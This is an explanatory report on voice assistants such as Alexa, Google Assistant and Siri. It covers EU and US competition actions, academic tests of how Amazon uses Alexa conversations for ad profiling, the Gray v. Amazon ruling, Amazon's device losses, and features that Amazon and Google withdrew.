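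Respondents complained that assistant providers could see how people used other companies' devices and services but gave those companies only limited data in return. A maker of smart lamps might know less than Amazon about how its customers use their lamps. The Commission noted that privacy is a good reason to limit sharing, but that companies can also use it as an excuse to keep data to themselves. Some respondents expected data from connected homes to be especially valuable to companies that already sold advertising, although they thought this business was not yet very advanced.

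Companies also feared losing their relationship with customers. Someone who says "turn on the heating" talks to Alexa or Google Assistant and may hardly notice who made the thermostat. If the thermostat stops responding, its maker may have to wait for Amazon or Google to fix the problem. Amazon and Google don't depend on another company in this way when they sell their own devices. They also mostly set the terms for other companies, through standard contracts that only prominent companies could negotiate.

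Users face a related obstacle when they want to switch assistants. Most companies surveyed said they let people download their personal data and take it elsewhere, but this was harder with data from voice assistants. Respondents said one reason is that a rival's assistant can't easily import old voice commands. A new entrant was also unlikely to give users an alternative, since respondents considered the cost of building a general voice assistant almost prohibitive.

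Companies raised all of these concerns, and the Commission recorded them without finding that Amazon, Google or Apple had broken the law. It said only that it might open separate investigations where practices appeared anticompetitive, and that each would need its own assessment. The Commission also noted that Amazon had recently revised some of its terms for other businesses in its automatic reordering services, which let a device such as a printer order its own supplies. The inquiry may have prompted this change, but the Commission did not say whether it had.

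### The Digital Markets Act

The Commission also passed its findings to the lawmakers then negotiating the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that took effect in stages from November 2022. The Act sets rules in advance for very large companies, which it calls gatekeepers, whereas in a normal antitrust case an authority has to prove that a particular practice broke competition law. The rules apply only to the gatekeepers' services that the Commission has designated.

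Virtual assistants are one type of service the Commission can designate. The Act defines them as software that handles spoken or written requests and gives access to other services or controls devices. According to Hausfeld's *Regulating artificial intelligence*, this definition was written with Alexa and Siri in mind. A gatekeeper must let users easily change the defaults on a designated assistant that steer them to the gatekeeper's own products. If Alexa were designated, Amazon might have to offer an easy way to send "add milk to my cart" to another store.

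When the European Commission reviewed the Digital Markets Act in April 2026, the Act covered 23 designated services from seven companies (*Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925*, 2026). These included Amazon's marketplace and advertising business and Google's search engine and Android phone operating system, but no voice assistants, so Alexa and Google Assistant were not covered. Many of those consulted wanted stronger rules for AI, but the Commission chose to concentrate on enforcing the existing ones, as Kirkwood (2026) explains in *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes*.

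The European Commission may still designate companies as gatekeepers for their AI assistants under the Digital Markets Act. Crofts (2026) reported in *AI assistants face EU review for possible 'gatekeeper' designation* that, by June 2026, large technology companies were telling the Commission how many people used their assistants. The numbers matter because the Act presumes that a sufficiently large company is a gatekeeper for any listed service with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and 10,000 business users a year. Crofts mentions assistants from Google's owner, Alphabet, and from Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. An assistant that books taxis probably fits the Act's definition of a virtual assistant, but a chatbot that only answers questions may not.

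The Commission designated OpenAI's ChatGPT as a very large search engine on August 31, 2026, but under a different law, the Digital Services Act (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). OpenAI must now assess the risks of ChatGPT's search function and submit to independent audits. These duties don't require it to give competitors access to anything.

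The Act has affected assistants most directly through Android. On July 16, 2026, the Commission told Google how to give rival AI assistants the same access to Android features that Gemini has. Users will be able to wake a rival by voice, as they do with "Hey Google," and let it act inside other apps, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). The measures are binding, but they are not a finding that Google broke the law and carry no fine. They apply to Android devices such as phones, so they would not have helped a speaker maker like Sonos.

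Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) notes that rivals need certification from Google, or a body it approves, before they can use five of the most valuable features, including the ability to operate other apps. Some of the criteria are vague, such as "advanced reasoning capabilities," so Google has room to delay a competitor. Some screening still seems sensible, because an unreliable assistant with access to someone's messages and banking app could do real damage. Most of the measures apply from the summer of 2027, but the deadline for wake words is August 2028, more than eight years after Spence's testimony.

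European authorities have also pursued the businesses behind Google's assistants. On July 2, 2026, the EU's highest court issued a final ruling upholding a €4.125 billion fine over Google's past practices with Android, according to PPC Land (2026). A separate case under the Digital Markets Act, about whether Google favors its own services in search results, was still undecided later that month.

### The American cases against Google and Amazon

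In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in *United States v. Google* that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search through exclusive contracts that made it the default on phones and in browsers. The ruling did not concern smart speakers, but the court included Google's assistants in the remedy.

The remedies Mehta announced in September 2025 forbid exclusive contracts for distributing Google Assistant, the Gemini app, Google's search engine and Chrome. Google can't require a phone maker to install Gemini in order to get Google's app store, and it can't stop a partner from also offering a rival's generative AI product. Mehta wanted to prevent Google from using its power in search to dominate generative AI in the same way. But he let Google keep paying for placement, so it can still outbid smaller rivals. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

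These terms are close to what Sonos asked for in 2020, the right to offer Google Assistant and a competitor together. But they came out of a case about phones and browsers, and Mehta did not rule on Sonos's complaint.

In September 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust and consumer protection law, and 17 states sued Amazon, alleging that it illegally maintains monopolies in its online store and in the services it sells to merchants. They accuse Amazon of filling shoppers' search results with paid advertisements, including ones it knows to be irrelevant, and of ranking its own products above others it knows to be better. Amazon denies breaking the law and says its practices benefit customers. In 2024, Judge John Chun let the main claims proceed without deciding whether they were true, and the court set the trial for February 2027.

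Another claim in the lawsuit, which is about Amazon's store rather than Alexa, may matter more to people who shop by voice. The FTC accuses Amazon of punishing merchants who charge less elsewhere. U.S. House staff described the practice in 2020, writing that Amazon scanned rival stores for lower prices and could suspend a merchant's account or make its offer harder to buy. One competitor told them that merchants responded by raising their prices on other sites. If so, asking a second assistant for the price of batteries would help less than it should, because the merchant would charge the same in both stores.

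## From 2021: Tests of what voice data is used for

Someone who asks Alexa how to calm a nervous dog doesn't learn whether Amazon has noted an interest in pets and will use it to choose her advertisements. The companies that complained to antitrust authorities mostly couldn't see this either, because the data is processed on Amazon's and Google's servers. In 2021, university researchers began to test how the data was used, without help from Amazon or Google.

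### How outsiders test a closed system

In the basic experiment, researchers open an account for an invented person with a particular interest, connect a speaker to it and have a computer voice ask questions that person might ask. They connect another speaker to a second account and leave it unused. If the company later treats the two accounts differently, the questions are the likely reason.

Researchers can look for differences by monitoring the home's router to see which servers a speaker contacts. Websites may also show the two accounts different advertisements, or advertisers may offer different prices for the advertising space. Users can ask the companies for some of the data held on them, which may include profiling labels, the traits or interests that a company assigns to a user. These labels are the most direct evidence of profiling, but the company decides what to disclose.

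### Ten Echo speakers and what they heard

Iqbal, Bahrami and colleagues used all of these methods on Alexa in *Your Echos are Heard*, which they posted in April 2022. They published a more cautious version in October 2023 as *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem*.

The researchers set up ten Echo speakers, each with its own Amazon account and internet address. Nine accounts represented people with different interests, such as fashion, pets or religion. For each interest, a program enabled the 50 skills with the most reviews in that category and spoke the sample phrases from the skills' descriptions. The tenth account was the control, with no skills enabled and nothing said to its speaker.

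Browsers, each logged in to one of the accounts, then visited the same 200 websites at the same time. When one of these sites auctions its advertising space, the bids are visible in the visitor's browser. Advertisers usually bid more to reach people they know something about, so higher bids suggest that information about the account has reached the auction. The researchers collected bids 6 times after enabling the skills and 25 times after talking to them.

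Enabling the skills made no clear difference to advertisers' bids. After the conversations, the median bid per thousand ad views was higher for all nine accounts than for the control.

| Account | Median bid | Compared with control | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets & Animals | 15.6¢ | 5.2 times | Yes |
| Religion & Spirituality | 12.0¢ | 4.0 times | Yes |
| Connected Car | 9.9¢ | 3.3 times | Yes |
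| Dating | 9.9¢ | 3.3 times | Yes |
| Navigation & Trip Planners | 9.9¢ | 3.3 times | Yes |
| Fashion & Style | 9.0¢ | 3.0 times | Yes |
| Smart Home | 7.1¢ | 2.4 times | No |
| Wine & Beverages | 6.5¢ | 2.2 times | No |
| Health & Fitness | 5.7¢ | 1.9 times | No |
| Control | 3.0¢ | | |

The study's best-known finding is that advertisers bid up to 30 times as much. That figure compares the highest bids for the Health & Fitness account, roughly $4.60, with the control's average bid of about 15 cents. Any account can attract an occasional very high bid, so comparing the highest bids for both accounts would have been fairer. Health & Fitness was also one of the three accounts whose bids, taken together, did not differ significantly from the control's. An increase of two to five times describes the results better.

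The accounts looked alike until the conversations, which is good evidence that the conversations mattered. But all nine comparisons depend on a single control account. If that account received unusually low bids during the later visits for some other reason, the bids for the other nine would all look high. The first version of the study had three more control accounts, which had browsed websites about health, science or computers without using a speaker, but the published version leaves them out.

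Amazon's records provide evidence that doesn't depend on auctions. Iqbal and colleagues asked Amazon for each account's data once after enabling the skills and twice after the conversations. Amazon had inferred advertising interests for three of the nine accounts. It labelled the Fashion & Style account as interested in fashion and beauty products, which fits an account that had talked only to fashion skills. Other labels fitted less well. Amazon listed electronics and tools as interests for the Health & Fitness account, and later listed pet supplies for the Smart Home account.

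However, the labels and the bids don't match well. Of the three accounts with labels, only Fashion & Style also received significantly higher bids. Pets & Animals had the highest median bid but no labels. Either Amazon's files leave out some of what it knows or infers, or something else was raising the bids. The study doesn't establish which, so its evidence that Amazon profiled some users from their use of Alexa is stronger than its evidence that this profiling caused each of the higher bids.

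The advertisements themselves added little evidence. The researchers examined 334 of the 20,210, choosing those from Amazon or from companies whose skills they had used because they thought these were the most likely to be personalized. They looked for products that appeared on only one account and matched its skills. They found a dehumidifier and essential oils on the Health & Fitness account, and a vacuum cleaner and its accessories on the Smart Home account. But Amazon's Kindle and Eero Wi-Fi router appeared only on the Religion & Spirituality account (14 and 12 times), so an advertisement can evidently appear on just one account without any obvious connection to its interests.

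### What encryption hid

The router recorded 446 of the 450 skills contacting Amazon, which handles every request first. The other four failed to load. Thirty-one skills also contacted outside companies, including Podtrac and Megaphone, which specialize in audio advertising and tracking. Six of the skills that contacted advertising and tracking services were not streaming skills, so Amazon's rules barred them from playing advertisements. They didn't play any, and the researchers couldn't tell why they had contacted those services.

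Iqbal and colleagues couldn't read what the Echos sent because it was encrypted. A connection to Podtrac might have carried a person's question or only a notice that an audio file had started playing. For the first version of their study, they built an imitation Echo from Amazon's software so that they could read the data before it was encrypted. The imitation communicated only with Amazon and couldn't run skills that stream audio, so they couldn't use it to see what the advertising companies received. Even if they had been able to read all of the home's traffic, they would have missed anything that Amazon's servers later sent to other companies.

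The researchers looked for signs of such sharing on the websites and found that 41 advertisers matched identifiers with Amazon, a practice known as cookie syncing. For example, Amazon might label a browser A17 while an advertiser labels it X52. Once the two companies have matched these identifiers, they can combine what they know about the person using the browser. The 41 advertisers in turn matched identifiers with 247 other companies.

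Matching identifiers could have let Amazon and advertisers exchange information about Alexa users, but it doesn't show that they did. Amazon received identifiers from the advertisers and did not send them its own. For most accounts, advertisers that had matched identifiers with Amazon bid more on average than those that hadn't, which the researchers treated as a sign of sharing. But their average bid was also about three times as high for the control account, even though nobody had spoken to that account's speaker. These advertisers may simply pay more for advertising.

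Information from the speaker most likely reached the ad auction through Amazon itself. The Navigation & Trip Planners skills contacted only Amazon, yet the account that used them still received significantly higher bids. Amazon buys advertising space on behalf of other companies, so it could use its own records to decide which users to bid more for without giving those records to anyone. The higher bids are therefore compatible with Amazon's claim that it doesn't share Alexa requests with advertising networks.

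A user who read a skill's privacy policy before enabling it would usually not have learned which companies would receive data. Only 188 of the 450 skills had a working link to a policy, and 129 of those policies did not mention Alexa or Amazon. Many covered all of a developer's products.

### Amazon's answer and its new wording

Amazon confirmed part of the study in April 2022. A spokeswoman told The Verge that if someone asks Alexa to order paper towels or play a song, the record of that purchase or song may influence the ads they see on Amazon and other sites. She also said that many of the study's conclusions rested on "inaccurate inferences or speculation."

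The dispute was partly about the wording of Amazon's denial. Between 2017 and 2019, Amazon told reporters three times that it did "not use customers' voice recordings for targeted advertising." That statement can be true even if Amazon targets advertisements using a record of what the customer bought by voice. Iqbal and colleagues found no evidence that Amazon gave recordings or transcripts to advertisers, and the published version of their paper states that Amazon does not directly use recordings to target advertisements. But a customer who read the denial could reasonably have concluded that talking to Alexa had no effect on the advertisements she saw.

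The distinction may matter to users, because people in *Voice Profiles vs. Text Transcripts* (2025) perceived less risk when a company personalized a service from transcripts alone than when it also used profiles of their voices. A recording can reveal more than its words, and Nautilus' *Your Voice Gives Away Valuable Personal Information* describes a method for measuring how much a voice clip discloses through features such as pitch. Amazon has patented a way to choose ads based on how someone sounds, such as advertising cough drops to a person with a cold, but the patent doesn't show that Amazon uses the method. Iqbal and colleagues couldn't have detected this kind of profiling by comparing accounts, because they used the same computer voice for every account.

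Amazon added to its Alexa privacy pages that it uses people's interactions with the assistant to target advertising. Iqbal and colleagues attribute the change to their study. The archived copies they cite from September and October 2022 still lacked this information, so Amazon seems to have waited at least five months. By then two customers had also sued. Iqbal said that the FTC and the European Consumer Organisation had shown interest in the findings, according to Ballard's *Your smart speaker data is used in ways that you might not expect*. Both the lawsuit and this interest could have encouraged Amazon to change its wording, but there is no sign that a rival's offer did.

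Amazon has since broadened its wording. In May 2026, its *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* gave the example of a person who asks for recipe ideas and then gets advertisements for cooking utensils. That person has not bought or played anything, so Amazon's 2022 explanation, which referred to records of purchases and songs, no longer covers everything it uses. By October 2026, Amazon stated in *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* that it may use what people do when shopping with Alexa to improve its product search.

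Users can turn off interest-based advertisements from Amazon on Alexa, but they still get advertisements and personalized recommendations. The setting doesn't cover advertisements in Amazon Music or on Fire TV, even when someone uses Alexa to control them. Users can use a separate setting to tell skill developers and radio providers not to target advertisements, but Amazon leaves it to those companies to respect the choice. Amazon also continues to send them an advertising identifier for purposes such as detecting fraud. The *Alexa Terms of Use* tell users who don't want Amazon to use sensitive information, "do not share it with Alexa."

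### Why the courts dismissed Gray v. Amazon

James Gray and Scott Horton, who each owned four Alexa devices, sued Amazon in June 2022, two months after the study first appeared. They accused the company of secretly using what people said to Alexa to target advertising and quoted its earlier denials. They wanted to represent all registered Alexa users in the United States who had received such advertisements.

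In January 2023, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington dismissed their complaint, *Gray v. Amazon.com*, without deciding whether the accusation was true. At this stage of a case, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and asks whether the alleged conduct would break the law. Judge Barbara Rothstein concluded that it would not, because the customers had agreed to the practice.

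She reasoned that people who register an Alexa device accept the Alexa terms of use, which incorporate Amazon's general privacy notice. In that notice, Amazon lists recordings of people speaking to Alexa as an example of the personal information it collects, and says it uses personal information for interest-based advertisements. Together, these passages allow Amazon to use even the recordings for advertising, although Amazon told the court that it used only transaction records.

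Gray and Horton's other claims failed too. The public denials might have misled someone, but the two men had not alleged that they saw or heard the denials before buying their devices, so they couldn't show that they had been harmed by them. Their privacy claim failed because Amazon had disclosed the practice. They also relied on a state law about using a person's voice in advertising, but the courts read it as covering the use of a distinctive voice to promote a product, as when an advertiser imitates a famous singer.

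In May 2023, Rothstein refused to let them file an amended complaint, and they appealed, according to MediaPost's *Alexa Users Seek To Revive Privacy Claims Over Ad Targeting*. The Ninth Circuit upheld both of her decisions on May 16, 2024, in *Gray v. Amazon.com* (2024). Its opinion doesn't bind other courts, but Rothstein's reasoning has helped Amazon since. In March 2026, her district court relied on it in *Garner v. Amazon.com* (2026), a case about recording and storing conversations, for the principle that a practice isn't deceptive if the company's policies disclose it.

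The rulings bind customers to a privacy notice even if they never read it, but let them sue over a misleading denial only if they saw it. Both rules are sensible, since contracts would be of little use if people could escape them by not reading them, and a statement can't mislead someone who never encountered it. Together, though, the rules let a company disclose a practice in a document that few people read and deny something very similar in the news.

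The ruling also shows how a company can meet the legal standard for disclosing a practice while the practice remains a hidden attribute in Gabaix and Laibson's sense. A sentence in a privacy notice satisfies a judge, but it doesn't affect competition unless shoppers read it and compare it with a rival's. Iqbal and colleagues looked for the information and didn't find it clearly stated in Amazon's policies, so few shoppers are likely to have noticed it.

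### Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri compared

Iqbal and colleagues tested only Amazon. David Choffnes, a computer scientist who worked on that study and a later comparison of all three assistants, described the question to Northeastern University: "When you ask them questions, are they just answering you?"

*Echoes of Privacy* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,171 experiments with 24,530 queries over 20 months. The researchers gave accounts different invented identities, asked questions that fitted them, and checked which labels the companies assigned to the accounts. They also tested whether speaking to an assistant led to different labels than using the web. The team posted the study in September 2024, before Alexa+ and Gemini for Home were released, so it covers only the older assistants.

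Amazon and Google assigned profiling labels, while the researchers found none from Siri. But a label alone doesn't show that a company learned something from a conversation, because Google had already labeled accounts that nobody had used.

This makes accuracy harder to judge. If a company labels every new account "homeowner," a researcher who invents a homeowner, asks about roof repairs and then finds the label might think it came from those questions. An invented renter would have received the same label. With equal numbers of homeowners and renters, the company would be right half the time without using anything they said. The useful measure is how often a label changes to fit the person after the conversations.

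The labels were sometimes wrong or inconsistent, and could take several days to weeks to change. A short experiment could therefore miss profiling. The delay also makes it harder to check whether opting out works, because a label that remains a few days after someone changes a setting may just not have been updated yet. Labels could also differ depending on whether the researchers used voice or the web, so findings about what Google learns from typed searches may not apply to its speakers.

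A wrong label isn't necessarily better for privacy than a correct one. The company has still collected the user's requests and drawn a conclusion from them, and the error may make advertisements less relevant. A default label on an unused account is less intrusive because it reveals nothing about the user, but the user may not be able to tell it apart from a label based on their requests.

### Does income explain the difference?

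Each company's use of labels fits how it makes money. Apple, which relies on selling devices, has none. Amazon's labels in the Iqbal study were mostly product categories, such as fashion or home and kitchen. Google's include traits such as homeownership, which are useful for selling advertising for products ranging from mortgages to furniture.

A company's source of income explains advertising profiles much better than it explains the human review of recordings in 2019. This makes sense because every assistant's speech recognition needs correcting, but an advertising profile is valuable mainly to a company that can earn money from it.

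If competition had pushed the companies toward what users preferred, they should have become more alike on profiling, or at least Amazon or Google should have advertised a cheap speaker that didn't profile users. By 2022, shoppers could have learned of the difference from 9to5Mac's *Amazon and third parties use Alexa voice data for ads*, which contrasted Amazon's practices with Apple's. But someone who wanted a small, cheap speaker was usually choosing between Amazon and Google, and both assigned labels, so she couldn't avoid profiling by switching from one to the other.

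The money involved may also have been too small to attract much attention. Bids for the nine accounts in the Iqbal study averaged about 28 cents per thousand views, compared with 15 cents for the control. At that difference, websites would earn less than $5 more a year from a person who saw 100 such advertisements a day, even if they received the full bids. Voice data may add less to bids for a real customer whose purchases Amazon already knows, or more if her conversations reveal more than sample phrases do. Advertisers pay this money, so the amount doesn't measure the harm to a user who dislikes the profiling.

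Another explanation for Apple's behavior is technical. According to Comparitech, Siri handles a larger share of requests on the device, while Amazon and Google send almost everything to their servers. A company can't easily build a profile from requests it never receives. But where to process requests is partly a business decision. Amazon removed its option for local voice processing on March 28, 2025, as it added generative AI to Alexa.

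Another explanation is Apple's reputation for privacy, which would suffer if researchers caught it profiling Siri users. If so, competition does explain Apple's behavior, but by letting it attract customers who value privacy, not by making all three companies treat users alike. Income and reputation are hard to separate, because a company that doesn't depend on advertising gives up less revenue when it promises privacy. Testing a speaker maker such as Sonos, which sells hardware but is less known for privacy, would help to separate them.

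A label proves that a company has classified someone. Finding no labels is weaker evidence, because Apple could have inferences that it doesn't include in the data it gives users. The evidence favors income over competition as an explanation of which companies profile users, but it isn't strong enough to rule out Apple's technology or reputation as the main cause.

A more recent comparison supports part of the contrast. De Clark, Bobkova and Shrestha (2026), in *Balancing Usability and Compliance in AI Smart Devices*, checked the assistants' settings and policies against Canadian privacy principles in the fall of 2025. Siri scored highest on compliance, and Google's privacy controls scored slightly higher than the others for ease of use. But only three young adults tried the controls, and the researchers tested Siri on a MacBook instead of a speaker. They assessed what the companies told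 users and what users could change, but not whether the companies profiled users.

### Assistants that remember conversations

Generative assistants make profiling harder to find because they can adapt an answer to a user without giving her a label such as "homeowner." Researchers can look for this by telling an assistant something about an invented person and later asking questions whose answers should depend on it. *Big Help or Big Brother* (2025) describes such tests on AI assistants that run in web browsers. The tests covered location, age, gender, wealth and interests. After a user's searches, responses from one assistant, Sider, showed signs of profiling or personalization on all five.

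Unlike these, Alexa+ is a voice assistant, but it also uses earlier conversations. By May 2026, Amazon said that Alexa might remember a user's conversation about Thai food when the user later asked for a restaurant. This is useful to the user, but advertisers would want this kind of knowledge too. A test would have to distinguish a better answer from a better-targeted advertisement, since the same memory could produce both.

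Skills can now also receive more information. When Iqbal and colleagues ran their experiments, Amazon passed skills only keywords from a request. With Alexa+, Amazon may add relevant details from other conversations. In Amazon's example, when someone asks a music skill for a vacation playlist, the skill also receives details of earlier discussions about snorkeling gear and beach destinations. Researchers could test this without breaking any encryption by publishing their own skill and recording what Amazon sends it.

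## 2022–2025: Financial losses and withdrawn features

Amazon had sold cheap speakers for years, expecting to earn money from their owners later. In November 2022, news reports based on internal figures suggested that it had not earned most of that money. Over the next two years, Amazon and Google both cut jobs and dropped products or features that people had already bought.

### How much Amazon lost

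Business Insider reported that Amazon's Worldwide Digital unit lost $3 billion in the first quarter of 2022 and that the devices business would lose about $10 billion over the year, according to Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa on track to lose $10 billion this year* (2022). Worldwide Digital included Prime Video, but Popular Science's *Alexa, why are you losing so much money?* notes that Alexa and other devices accounted for the "vast majority" of the quarterly loss.

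In July 2024, the Wall Street Journal published an article based on documents covering a longer period. Kanebridge News' *Alexa Is in Millions of Households—and Amazon Is Losing Billions*, a reprint of that article, puts the devices business's losses at more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. Losses were over $5 billion in 2018 and over $6 billion in 2019, which leaves roughly $14 billion for the other three years. A $10 billion loss in 2022 would have been about twice the loss in a typical earlier year. Losses may have grown that much, but the 2022 figure was a projection and may include some of Prime Video's costs, so the Journal's figures are safer to use.

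Both figures cover Amazon's whole devices business, which makes Kindle e-readers, Fire TV sticks and Ring doorbells as well as Alexa products. The business also spent more than $1 billion developing a home robot called Astro. Kindle and Ring made money, so the other products together must have lost more than the business as a whole.

Roughly estimating the loss per device requires a sales figure, but Amazon's covers a different period from the losses. SmartHouse's *Amazon Has Been Losing Billions For Nearly A Decade Flogging Hardware Devices* reports that Amazon had sold more than 500 million Alexa devices by 2023. Some of those sales came before 2017 or after 2021, so Amazon probably sold well under 500 million from 2017 through 2021.

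| Alexa devices sold, 2017–2021 (assumed) | $25 billion divided by devices sold |
|---|---|
| 250 million | $100 |
| 350 million | $71 |
| 500 million | $50 |

These figures assign the whole loss to Alexa devices, including the money spent on Astro, and leave out Kindles without Alexa. They indicate the rough scale of the loss, but not how much Amazon lost on each Echo Dot.

Hardware discounts can explain only a small part of a loss this large. Amazon lost an estimated $1 to $16 on each Dot during its deepest sales, based on the cost of parts, and Popular Science reports that Echo devices sold for roughly what they cost to make and deliver. Staff probably cost much more. The devices business employed over 15,000 people at its peak, and if each cost Amazon $250,000 a year, the total would be $3.75 billion, or three quarters of the average annual loss. One former senior employee told the Journal,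 "We worried we've hired 10,000 people and we've built a smart timer." Amazon also paid for servers to answer requests that earned it nothing.

Price records alone couldn't show whether Amazon cut prices in response to Google or just for the holidays, but a former member of the Echo team told the Journal that the team constantly checked Google's prices and joked about racing Google to the bottom. This is one person's memory, but it is direct evidence that competition helped keep speakers cheap. Amazon also had its own reasons for low prices. A former executive said the plan was to get Alexa into homes first and work out how to make money later, and the first Echo Dot went on sale before Google had a speaker.

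### How Amazon justified the losses

Inside Amazon, the Echo looked better than these losses suggest because of a measure called "downstream impact." A team of economists developed it in 2011 to estimate how much customers spend elsewhere at Amazon after they buy a product. The measure makes sense for a Kindle, whose owner will probably buy e-books. The devices team gets credit for some of that revenue even though another division sells the books. Ring doesn't depend much on such estimates because more than half of the people who buy its camera doorbell also pay for a security subscription.

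The Echo's case was weaker. The devices team claimed part of what customers spent on shopping and Amazon Music, and some of the Journal's sources said it used the top of the estimated range when pitching to senior managers. Several teams could claim the same revenue. If a household bought an Echo and a Fire TV stick and then joined Prime for $119 a year, each team might claim $80 of the fee, and Amazon's internal figures would show $160 of benefit from $119 of revenue.

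Even without double counting, the household might have joined Prime anyway, so the right measure is how much more it spends than a similar household without an Echo. If Amazon keeps 5% of retail sales as profit, it needs $1,000 of additional purchases to recover a $50 loss on a device. At that margin, the $400 that RBC Capital Markets once expected customers to spend through their Echos would earn Amazon $20.

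An Amazon spokeswoman told the Journal that more than half of Echo owners had used the device to shop, but declined to say how much they bought or how often. Former members of the Alexa shopping team said the purchases did not add up to meaningful revenue.

In its full reply, which GeekWire printed, Amazon did not dispute the $25 billion. It said it looks at its businesses "through different lenses," including how they help each other grow, and that the devices organization had built numerous profitable businesses. This is a fair objection to treating the whole $25 billion as wasted, since a devices division can lose money while the company gains. But Amazon hasn't published the figures that would show this. Andy Jassy, who became chief executive in 2021 and could see those figures, apparently had doubts about downstream impact as a measure too, since he often asked teams to show how they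 would make a profit without counting it.

The failure of this plan partly benefited users. Echo owners got the up-front discount that Gabaix and Laibson describe, plus years of free service, and Amazon recovered less than it had expected. But the failure also gave Amazon a reason to cut costs or find new ways to charge existing owners.

### Job cuts and abandoned features

In November 2022, Amazon began cutting about 10,000 corporate and technology jobs. The devices division would lose the most jobs, according to a New York Times report cited by Fortune (2022). Jassy told employees that Amazon still believed in Alexa but that the economy was difficult. Twitter and Facebook were cutting jobs at the same time, so the losses on devices weren't the only reason for Amazon's cuts.

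Amazon also stopped selling some devices. In October 2022 it discontinued Glow, a video-calling device for children that had launched a year earlier and lost money on every sale. It discontinued the Halo fitness band in 2023 and a business version of the Astro robot in July 2024.

Google made its cuts later, confirming to Semafor on January 10, 2024, that it was laying off hundreds of people who worked on Google Assistant. The company said the restructuring would help it improve the assistant as it explored newer AI (Semafor, *Google lays off hundreds working on its voice-activated assistant*, 2024). Three months earlier, it had announced that it would build a new version using Bard, its chatbot at the time.

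A day after the layoffs, Dukellis (2024), in *Changes we're making to Google Assistant*, announced that Google would remove "underutilized" features to concentrate on quality and reliability. Engadget's *Google removes 'underutilized' Assistant features to focus on 'quality and reliability'* counted at least 17 of them. Owners could no longer wake up to music or a radio station, use a stopwatch on a speaker or smart display, or save recipes in a cookbook. Google suggested substitutes for many of these features, such as an ordinary alarm or a routine (a series of actions that users set up themselves). In another round of changes, Google ended support for Assistant on car accessories that connect by Bluetooth or an AUX plug, so owners could no longer use it through them.

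Dropping features that few people use can benefit everyone else if the staff then fix more important problems. Engadget pointed out that Google didn't explain how removing commands would improve the assistant. More people may also have been affected than the word "underutilized" implies. If 1% of owners used each of the 17 features and nobody used more than one, 17% of owners would have lost a feature they used.

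Outside developers had already lost their main way of reaching people through Google's speakers because Google had shut down Conversational Actions, its counterpart to Alexa skills, in favor of Android apps. *Google Assistant Cuts* (2024) describes this step as a possible sign of the layoffs to come. Developers could still reach people with Android phones, but an Android app is no use on a speaker, so speaker owners had fewer services from companies other than Google.

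Google cut back on Assistant while preparing to replace it, and competition probably encouraged this. By then Google was also competing with OpenAI, whose ChatGPT made the old assistants look limited. This gave Google good reason to move engineers from Assistant to its replacement. However, owners of Google speakers lost the stopwatch feature in 2024 and had to wait for a better assistant.

### The volume control Google removed

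Two years earlier, Google had removed a speaker function because of a dispute with Sonos, a competitor that also complained to Congress about Google's contracts. Sonos had sued Google for patent infringement. In January 2022 the U.S. International Trade Commission found that Google had infringed five Sonos patents and banned imports of the products involved, including Nest speakers and Pixel phones, according to *Sonos Wins Major Patent Battle with Google in ITC* (2022) by Orrick, the law firm that represented Sonos.

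To comply with the Sonos ruling, Google changed the software on speakers that people already owned. Someone playing the same music in the kitchen, living room and bedroom could no longer turn all three speakers down together and had to adjust each one separately. Android Central's *Google Nest speakers are losing this handy feature due to Sonos ruling* explains that the group volume control would stop working in the Google Home app, by voice and on Google's smart displays, and that a phone's volume buttons would no longer control the group. Google said most speaker groups would otherwise work as before, but Tom's Guide's *Google Nest speakers just lost a key feature* reports that some owners were angry about the change.

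The case for Sonos is that patents encourage companies to invent features such as a good way to control several speakers. Without patents, a much larger company can copy an invention and sell it for less. Users may gain in the long run if such rulings encourage more invention. Google could also have kept the feature by paying for a license, if the two companies could agree on a price. The ruling protected Sonos's inventions, but neither company had to compensate people who had bought speakers with a working group volume control.

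The change most inconvenienced households with several speakers, which would also have had to spend the most to switch to another brand. It didn't affect anyone with a single speaker. Like Google's removal of YouTube from the Echo Show, the change made a product worse after the sale because of a dispute that didn't involve the owner.

### The end of local voice processing on the Echo

In 2025 Amazon withdrew a privacy option that it had introduced less than four years earlier. At an event in September 2021, it announced that American owners of the fourth-generation Echo and the Echo Show 10 would soon be able to have the audio of their requests processed on the device. The device would then delete the recording without sending it to Amazon's servers (Amazon, 2021). Amazon said at the same event that it was moving more computing onto its devices because this mattered to customers.

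Amazon ended the "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" option on March 28, 2025. By then it was available on the fourth-generation Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15, and only in the United States with the device set to English, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Amazon said less than 0.03% of customers used it. The company explained that it was adding generative AI features to Alexa that rely on cloud processing.

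The option protected less than its name might suggest. TechRadar's *No, Amazon isn't changing how all Echos process your voice requests* explains that the speaker turned the request into text and sent it to Amazon, where Alexa processed it. Amazon still learned, for example, that someone had asked about a medical clinic. It didn't receive the person's voice or any background conversation, so nobody at Amazon could listen to a recording.

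After March 28, customers could still choose "Don't save recordings," and Amazon automatically switched people who had used the old option to this setting. Their recordings now went to Amazon, which promised to delete them after processing. This required owners to trust Amazon more, because they can't see whether a server has deleted something. TechSpot reported that the setting also disables Voice ID, which recognizes who is speaking, so a household that wants Alexa to tell its members apart has to let Amazon save recordings.

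Amazon's figure of 0.03% depends on who counts as a customer, since most Echo models couldn't process speech this way. If one customer in twenty owned a suitable device and used it in English in the United States, then just under 0.6% of those who could turn on the option did so, which is still very few. But the option was off by default, and few owners had used Amazon's older privacy controls either. Low use shows that few people found the setting and wanted it, but not how many would have kept it if it had been the default.

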